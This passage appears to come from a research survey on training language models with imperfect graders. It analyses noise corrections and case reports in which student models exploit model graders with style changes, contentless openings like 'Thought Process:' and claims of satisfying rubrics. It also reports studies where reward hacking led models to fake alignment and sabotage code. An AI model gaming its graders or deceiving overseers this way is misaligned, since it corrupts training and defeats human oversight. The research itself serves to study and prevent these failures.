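When the student makes several updates from one batch, clipping limits how much a mistaken grade can change a token's probability. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments and tested it separately in 50-step runs with Dr. GRPO. The student was Llama-3.2-1B, and software reversed accurate verdicts on GSM8K answers at three pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates, which the columns list in that order.

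| Clipping bounds (below, above) | 10%, 20% | 20%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| 0.2, 0.2 (as in PPO) | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.2, 0.28 (as in DAPO) | 57.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.1, 0.15 | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

The usual clipping bounds added about six points at every error rate. If clipping worked by limiting the effect of grading errors, the gain should have grown with the error rate, but it barely did. Clipping probably steadied training in general, though we can't be sure without a run on exact grades. Very tight clipping made results worse, especially where the grades had the most errors.

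Clipping can also make a student look more tolerant of bad grades than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that clipping lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies whatever the grades are. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gain.

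### The KL penalty

The KL penalty lowers the student's final accuracy when the grader's errors are random, as the formulas of Mroueh and of El Mansouri and colleagues show. When the errors are exploitable, the penalty should discourage the student from writing a trigger that the starting model rarely wrote, but it did not stop the student models trained by Liu and colleagues from reward hacking.

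The usual settings may be too weak for that purpose. When training fully optimises the objective in Mroueh's analysis, the odds of one response over another grow by a factor of

$$e^{(A_1-A_2)/\beta}$$

compared with the reference model. With DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04 and a difference in advantage of 1, the factor is about 72 billion, enough for a trick that starts in one response per million to take over. Real runs stop long before this limit. A penalty strong enough to keep such a trick rare would also keep the student from learning much else.

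### Normalising several grades separately

GDPO normalises each grade separately before adding the grades together, which can give an unreliable grade more influence. Suppose half the responses in a group are right and score 1, while the other half are wrong and score 0. A second grade, for clarity, varies only because of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ordinary GRPO adds the two grades before normalising, so the noise typically moves an advantage by about 0.1. Under GDPO, the noise counts as much as correctness unless the developer gives clarity a smaller weight. If the noisy grade instead has the wider range, GDPO reduces its influence.

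Adjusting the weights during training can also amplify a grader's errors. Qian and colleagues raise a grade's weight when its average is below a target, and lower the weight at a slower rate when the average is above the target. If a grader wrongly rejects many good responses, its average stays low and its weight keeps growing, up to the limit the developer sets. These effects follow from the update rules and are not measured results.

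### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, it is possible to undo the average effect of the errors. As before, let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A wrong response has an expected grade of $a$, and a right one has an expected grade of $a+J$. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtract $a$ from the grade $r$ and divide by J:

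$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

A grader with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$ accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a corrected grade of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. The average corrected grade is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for right responses and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for wrong ones, so the corrected grades equal the true grades on average.

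Ordinary GRPO would erase this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the grades leaves the advantages unchanged. Gupta and Joshi describe the correction as coming after group normalisation for this reason. More exactly, El Mansouri and colleagues correct the grades first, subtract the group's mean as usual, and then divide by something other than the standard deviation of the grades. Their divisor is an estimate of the standard deviation the true grades would have. They take the variance of the corrected grades and remove the part that grading errors add:

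$$Z=\text{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,b(1-b)+(1-\bar r)\,a(1-a)}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected grade, which estimates the share of right responses. The divisor is $\sqrt Z$.

Suppose the grader accepts four responses out of eight.

1. The mean corrected grade is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.43, so about 43% of the responses are probably right.
2. Each corrected grade is 0.71 above or below the mean, so the variance is 0.51.
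3. Grading errors account for 0.27 of that, which leaves 0.24. The divisor is its square root, 0.49.
4. The advantages are 1.44 for accepted responses and −1.44 for rejected ones, instead of 1 and −1.

The next table shows how this affects right and wrong responses on average. The last column is for a perfect grader and a group in which 43% of responses are right.

| | Ordinary GRPO | Corrected | Perfect grader |
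|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of right responses | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Average advantage of wrong responses | −0.60 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

(The researchers divide by one less than the group size when they calculate the variance, which would make the advantages here ±1.27.)

The correction does not identify which accepted responses are wrong. A false positive in this group also gets 1.44 instead of 1, so the average is right but each update is noisier.

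The formula can fail on hard questions. If all eight responses to a question were wrong, this grader would still accept 1.6 of them on average. If it accepts only one, the estimated share of right responses is −11%, and $Z$ is negative. The algorithm replaces a negative $Z$ with a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.01, the accepted response gets an advantage of 12.5, compared with 2.65 in ordinary GRPO, although it is probably a false positive. A developer who uses the method with GRPO would need a higher floor or a limit on the advantages.

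### What the correction achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on GSM8K with the two reward models as graders. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Student | Grader | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based, 8 billion | Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath, 7 billion | Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based, 8 billion | Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% |
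| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath, 7 billion | Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based, 8 billion | GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath, 7 billion | GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% |

On programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter grader that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the Qwen student gained 1.5 points and the Llama student gained 0.1. The correction also helped students of up to 4 billion parameters in tests with planted random errors. In the clipping experiment, it added 2 to 8 points when used with the usual bounds, but almost nothing when clipping was very tight.

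The gains are all in the same direction, but a comparison within the paper shows how uncertain each one is. In the GRPO experiments, a third group of runs corrected the grades and then divided by their ordinary standard deviation. According to the paper's mathematics, these runs should match the uncorrected ones, but with the Llama-based grader they scored 3.7 points lower. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. Chance is the simpler explanation, since each setting had only one run. If chance can produce a 3.7-point difference, it could also produce either of the GRPO gains in the table, which are both smaller.

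Under Dr. GRPO the divisor is always 1, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all questions, so this multiplier is constant throughout a run. It doesn't change the ranking of the responses or the balance between questions, and the optimiser, a version of Adam, largely cancels changes in overall scale. The correction therefore mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the advantages. For a J of 0.7, it should have almost the same effect as lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.007. If a run with uncorrected grades and the weaker penalty did equally well, there would be no need to estimate the error rates.

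Estimating them requires questions with known answers. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training questions, about 1,494, and corrupted half of the right answers to see how many the grader would accept. By their formula, a sample of this size gives J to within 0.11 with 95% confidence. The estimate also has the same weaknesses as other tests on fixed answers.

### Backward and forward corrections

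*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections. The backward correction uses the formula above, which requires both error rates, to recover the true grade on average from the observed one. Dividing by J makes it unstable for poor graders. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.5, J is 0.1, and the corrected grades are 6 for accepted responses and −4 for rejected ones.

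The forward correction changes the weight of each response in the update, so that the update points in the right direction on average. It needs only the false-negative rate. A simple pair of weights shows how this is possible: $b$ for an accepted response and $-(1-b)$ for a rejected one. The average weights are then

$$\text{right: }(1-b)\,b-b\,(1-b)=0,\qquad \text{wrong: }a\,b-(1-a)(1-b)=-J$$

On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong responses but doesn't directly change that of right ones. Right responses still become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The false-positive rate affects only how fast this happens. With the same poor grader, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, far smaller than 6 and −4.

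A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, so any pair of weights only shifts and rescales the original grade. Group normalisation undoes both changes, so it would cancel the forward correction too.

Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training in mathematics, and that training with the forward correction was faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they had a small language model recheck some answers that a program had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. When the program rejected right answers because of their format, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real grading programs, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

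Uncorrected errors also hurt performance outside the training task. In the same experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Wrong answers the student already believes

Both corrections assume that an error depends only on whether the response is right. Zhu and Kang tested what happens when it doesn't, using the 7-billion-parameter student and the reference answers made from its own mistakes. With half the references wrong, they compared ordinary GRPO with five alternatives:

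- Dr. GRPO
- DAPO
- TIS, which corrects for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them
- SAPO, which adapts its clipping to the advantages
- the forward correction, with the true error rates supplied

None of the five optimiser variants beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. Giving the students several attempts per problem showed no improvement either.

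The correction fails because it uses average error rates. For the choice between the right answer and the student's usual mistake, J is −1 on questions where the reference is wrong and 1 on questions where it is correct. The correction treats both kinds of question alike, so it cannot reverse the direction of training only where the reference is wrong.

The forward correction also brought no consistent benefit in the experiments on turning questions into database queries, which used real annotation errors. Students trained with it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on examples with corrected annotations, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 for ordinary GRPO. As the student, GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive. From the formula, we should expect it to increase the reward for the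 trigger along with all other rewards.

### Stopping early and penalising shortcuts

Stopping training early lowers accuracy if the grader's errors are random, because the student is still improving, but stopping at the right time can preserve most of what the student learned if it is exploiting the grader. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, keeping the 8-billion-parameter student's checkpoint from its peak would have saved 17.1 points on science questions, more than twice as much as dropping half the rubric criteria. Finding the peak requires an audit grader.

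A more direct approach lowers the advantage of responses that look like cheating. Gupta and Joshi trained Phi-4-mini, a student of 3.8 billion parameters, on programming tasks where it could overwrite the program that graded it. They used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in the student's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of responses in which the pattern was strong. Cheating fell from 99.9% of responses to 24.9%, and the share of problems the student really solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern while the student was writing reduced cheating only to 72.3%. The experiment covers a single exploit, and a student might learn to cheat in ways that do not produce the pattern.

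### Small students and single graders

The students in the random-error experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most of them worked on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Larger students appear mainly in the database experiments, where the errors were in the references. A larger student may need less help with random errors, because it gives more right answers to reinforce from the start, but it can also write a wider range of responses that might exploit a grader. We can't tell which effect matters more from experiments on small students.

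Most comparisons also use one grader, one run per setting, and default values for everything else. Changing the advantages alters the effective strength of the KL penalty, so an algorithm can win because its default penalty happened to suit the task. Running each algorithm several times with the penalty adjusted for it would show whether this had happened, but would take several times as much compute.

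In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Seven studies tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models, and some of those defences changed the grader instead of the optimiser. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, from a family that has improved even when trained on random rewards.

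## Reports from real training runs

Most of the experiments so far were designed to study grading errors, and in many of them the researchers chose the errors. Case reports come from people who were training a model for some other purpose and noticed that something had gone wrong. These reports can reveal flaws that no one had thought to test for, but they rarely establish a cause, because the runs weren't designed to isolate one.

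### One run in sixteen

The best-documented case is Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Su wanted to train models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their skill at mathematics and general knowledge. Su used GRPO to train four student models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, once on each of four reward mixtures, for 16 runs in total.

One reward came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. GPT-4o compared the student's answers with reference answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Su tracked progress partly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, and GPT-4o graded those answers too.

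Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained on the HotpotQA reward alone. GPT-4o accepted around 5% of its SimpleQA answers for about 400 steps, then about 95% a few hundred steps later. Over the same period, the share of its HotpotQA answers that were accepted rose from about 30% to 95%.

Training on HotpotQA does not teach a small model the obscure facts needed for SimpleQA, so Su checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. The table shows results on 150 SimpleQA questions, with the trained students evaluated at the end of training.

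| Student | Answers GPT-4o accepted | Answers containing the reference | Share of accepted answers without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA reward only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA reward only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The 4-billion-parameter student was no more accurate after training, but GPT-4o accepted six times as many of its answers. The percentages correspond to 40 accepted answers among the 140 that lacked the reference answer, compared with 1 among 138 before training. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on this student's answers therefore rose from under 1% to 29%, although the grader was the same. Text matching can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but that would not explain such a large change.

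Su's training curves reach about 95%, but the figure in the sample from the end of training is 31.3%. Su does not explain the difference in the post, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even at 31.3%, most of the accepted answers were wrong.

Testing on SimpleQA did not reveal that the student had learned to exploit the grader, even though the student had never trained on those questions. New questions can show whether a student has memorised the old ones, but not whether it has learned to exploit the grader if the same grader marks the answers.

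### Regrading and reformatting

Su first tested whether GPT-4o had been grading inconsistently. GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA responses five times and accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time. Across the two test sets, between 95% and 97% of answers got the same grade every time. The errors were systematic, so a vote over several calls would not have removed them.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the student's responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in the other runs, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also longer and had more bold text and bullet points.

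Su tested whether this style was inflating the grades by having GPT-4o and then GPT-5 reformat the responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o graded the reformatted responses. All the students in the next table have 4 billion parameters.

| Student | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
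| HotpotQA reward only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA reward only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the acceptance rate of the ordinary students by 7 to 17 points. The suspect student's rate fell slightly in three of its four comparisons, which Su takes as a sign that its style already suited the grader almost perfectly. But in the fourth it rose 10 points, nearly as much as the ordinary students' rates.

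The test is also weak because GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many of the answers, and either could have added a correct fact to a response while reformatting it. Su could have checked for this by searching the reformatted responses for the reference answers, but the post reports no such check. Better formatting and added facts would explain the larger gains with GPT-5 equally well.

Formatting probably explains only part of the jump. Reformatting raised the untrained student's SimpleQA score to between 17% and 20%, about halfway to the trained student's 31.3%. Some of the rest may come from the "Key context" sections, which go beyond formatting by supplying false evidence for the answer.

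### Why the cause remains unknown

Each combination of student and reward had only one run. The failure might depend on the student's size, on the absence of other rewards or on which responses the student happened to sample early in training. Three other students trained on the HotpotQA reward alone without such a jump, so using that reward alone is not enough to cause the failure. Repeating the failed run with several random seeds would show how much chance contributed.

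The original grading prompt was OpenAI's long SimpleQA template, with worked examples and rules for special cases. Su later replaced it with a five-line prompt, and the grader now judges only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su has trained many more models since then and has not seen the problem again.

That record is encouraging but weak evidence that the old prompt caused the failure. If every run had a one-in-sixteen chance of failing this way, whatever the prompt, 20 later runs would all be clean 28% of the time, and it would take 47 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%. Su does not say how many later runs there were, and the grader's sampling temperature changed along with the prompt. Grading the saved responses again with the new prompt would be a quicker way to test whether the grader now rejects them.

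### A grader that accepted an opening phrase

Zhao and colleagues began testing contentless responses after one of their training runs failed. The student was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the grader was Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large. The grader had a reference answer for every question. They trained the student with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to GRPO, using four responses per question and one pass through 30,000 questions.

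During the run, the student's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained student 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and another 3% with a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The grader judged about 90% of these responses correct.

The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but this did not prevent the collapse. The KL divergence between the student and its starting model rose sharply as the responses shrank. A developer tracking either the divergence or the response length would have seen the problem. In Su's run, the responses grew longer and looked more thorough, so an alarm for short answers would not have gone off.

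Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders sometimes answer the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the student's. That would explain why a capable model can accept an empty response and why removing the question from the prompt helped so much in mathematics.

Their fix was the fine-tuning described earlier, which added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-72B, the model that had failed as a grader, labelled the ordinary examples.

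Much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. On open-domain reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 68.3% of the time. An earlier 7-billion-parameter grader, trained only on the 160,000 labels, accepted it 10.9% of the time, and the repaired grader, which is the same size, accepted it 2.0% of the time. A small grader can learn a larger model's verdicts on ordinary answers without learning all of its blind spots.

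Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired graders on fixed answers and did not report training a student with these graders. They also note that their examples cover only phrases that open a solution. Closing statements that the work has been checked could cause similar errors.

### Students that vouch for their own answers

Later work found that kind of error in training with rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares ways of preparing a student for reinforcement learning. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the student's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it required. The grader could still give such responses high scores.

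By step 600, all eight responses in 41.2% of groups had full marks. If the reward also includes a length penalty, that penalty alone determines which responses training encourages in those groups.

To measure the problem, the researchers searched for responses with phrases that claim correctness and had Qwen3-32B regrade them. For each criterion about content, the grader had to quote the lines that met it. Under this rule, claiming to have derived a formula earns no credit unless the response includes the derivation. The rule should also help prevent the error Mahmoud and colleagues often found, in which a grader fills in something the response left out. It would help less with invented facts, because a grader can quote those.

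A much larger grader does not always prevent such errors. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student learned to predict what would happen after each action in simulated household tasks. When Qwen3-235B, with more than thirty times as many parameters, graded the predictions, it gave high scores to some that showed no real understanding of the environment.

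### Where developers use model graders

Developers of large models publish less detail about their failures, but their technical reports show where they trust a model's grades. Four accounts from 2025 can be compared: *DeepSeek-R1*, *MiniMax-M1*, Moonshot AI's description of Kimi K2 on its Kimi website, and the Allen Institute's documentation of Olmo 3.

| Student | Graded by programs | Graded by a model | Grader |
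|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, about 660 billion parameters | Mathematics, code, logic | Helpfulness, safety | Reward models with the student's architecture |
| MiniMax-M1, 456 billion | Mathematics, code, logic | Science questions whose answers take many forms, writing, general requests | A model trained as a grader |
| Kimi K2, about 1 trillion | Mathematics, code, logic | Writing and other open-ended tasks | K2 itself |
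| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | Mathematics, code, precise instructions | General chat | Qwen3-32B |

All four developers graded answers with programs wherever a program could check them. They used model grades for a minority of the training. MiniMax had about 25,000 questions for a model to grade and more than 130,000 for programs. For the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, about a fifth of the 105,000 questions were general chat. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

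Only the smaller Olmo 3 model clearly had a grader larger than itself, so evidence from small models trained with much larger graders may not apply to the largest models.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax on reward hacking

DeepSeek says it kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen students exploit them in large training runs, and because retraining a reward model to repair it takes computation and complicates the process.

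DeepSeek trained a reward model to grade helpfulness, which a program could not do. To reduce known biases in the training data, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times in randomised order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the data. This left 66,000 pairs for training.

The student exploited the helpfulness reward anyway. DeepSeek's report shows this reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell, so DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps. The comparison does not prove that the grades were wrong, since a student could become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming. New human ratings of the responses would have shown whether they had become more helpful.

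The helpfulness model graded only the part of the response meant for the user, so its grades put no pressure on the student's reasoning. The safety model graded the reasoning as well, which OpenAI's policy on grading the chain of thought would not allow.

MiniMax's main difficulty was that its graders gave higher scores to longer responses, even when shorter ones were better reasoned. Before training the student, the developers tried to correct this by adding responses of many lengths to the graders' training data, including examples designed to fool them, and by changing the graders' architecture. These measures often seemed adequate before reinforcement learning but failed during it.

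MiniMax therefore began to monitor response length while the student trained. If responses grew longer without any gain in task success, the developers immediately recalibrated the grader. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores. They do not report how often they had to intervene or how much the student had changed by then. MiniMax had run tests on fixed answers and still encountered the bias in training, which supports the suspicion that such tests understate exploitable errors.

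For open-ended tasks, MiniMax's grader compared each response with a fixed reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better. This requires only one comparison per response. As the student improves, however, there will be more groups in which every response beats the reference and gets a 1, so the grades no longer show which responses are better.

### Kimi K2 and Olmo 3

Kimi K2 used rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses. According to a summary by DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, the rubrics combined general values such as clarity with strict rules, including bans on opening with praise and on justifying the response. The second ban targets responses that include arguments for their own quality, a habit that *OPD Before RL* later described.

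Moonshot also kept training K2 as a grader during the run, using tasks with checkable answers. The hope is that a model that gets better at judging mathematics will also get better at judging prose. That may hold for factual claims in an essay, but a grader's correct verdict on an equation doesn't show whether it overrates confident writing.

In Olmo 3, a model grader helped limit how much a student exploited the program that checked its answers. The Allen Institute trained a 7-billion-parameter student only on instructions that a program could check, such as limits on length or required words. Its score on such instructions rose, but its score for general chat on AlpacaEval fell. When the training also included mathematics, code and chat graded by Qwen3-32B, the student followed instructions about as well and kept its chat score.

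The developers credit the model grader with keeping the responses well formed. The other added tasks may also have helped, and AlpacaEval is graded by a language model too. In the 32-billion-parameter version built for quick answers, the final stage of reinforcement learning included model-graded chat, but the AlpacaEval score still fell from 69.7 to 59.8 while the AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9.

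### Does exploiting a reward lead to other misbehaviour?

A student that learns to look for weaknesses in any grader would be more dangerous than one that learns a bad habit such as adding headings. The Fudan survey by Wang and colleagues argues that such habits can lead to the more dangerous behavior, because training on shortcuts may teach a model to treat the grader as something separate from the task. The training cases mentioned earlier, in which Claude Mythos Preview considered how a grader would score its work, may be a sign of this.

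The main evidence comes from programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used synthetic documents or instructions to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat. They then trained it on programming tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training process.

The model learned to cheat on the tasks. In separate tests it also cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' goals and tried to sabotage code, including code for the research project itself. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

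The rewards in that experiment came from software tests, not from a model's grades. This may matter because a program that makes a test suite report success without running is easy to recognise as cheating, whereas a student can drift into a style that a grader likes without any such trick. One of the successful remedies was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating spread much less to other behaviour, so how the model interprets the exploit seems to affect what else it learns.

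*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) studied behaviour closer to exploiting a grader. It fine-tuned models on harmless examples in which the response games a stated grading method, for instance by filling a text with the keywords that an evaluator will count. Some of the models then showed unrelated misbehaviour. However, they had learned the tricks by imitating the examples rather than discovering them through reinforcement learning. A direct test would look for misbehaviour on unrelated tasks in students like Su's, which had exploited a model grader unprompted.

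Such a test would have to cover many situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour, so that a model appears safe until a prompt contains a cue that triggers it.

### What the published cases leave out

Published cases probably overrepresent sudden collapses and underrepresent student models that picked up a modest bias, because researchers notice dramatic failures most easily. Su investigated because the score on an unrelated test jumped from 5% to 95%. If it had risen from 24% to 35%, the run might have looked like a success. Reformatting alone produced a change of about that size on HotpotQA.

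Companies also have little reason to disclose a weakness in a grader they still use, and their reports on finished models usually mention only the problems they solved. A technical report that doesn't mention reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

For the same reason, we can't estimate how common these failures are. Most reports describe a single run. Su is unusual in reporting the number of unaffected runs, but even if those 16 runs were interchangeable, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, at 95% confidence.

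Controls are rare because they take as much compute as the original run. DeepSeek shows no matching run without the helpfulness reward, and MiniMax changed its graders and its reward processing together, so neither report shows what worked. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* includes one useful control, but its final method did not rely on the 235-billion-parameter grader. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter student on the same data for the same time, with a reward that checked only whether the output was well formed. It scored 15.1 on the household tasks, while the untrained model scored 13.0 and the student with the full reward scored 32.6. Learning the format accounted for about a tenth of the improvement.
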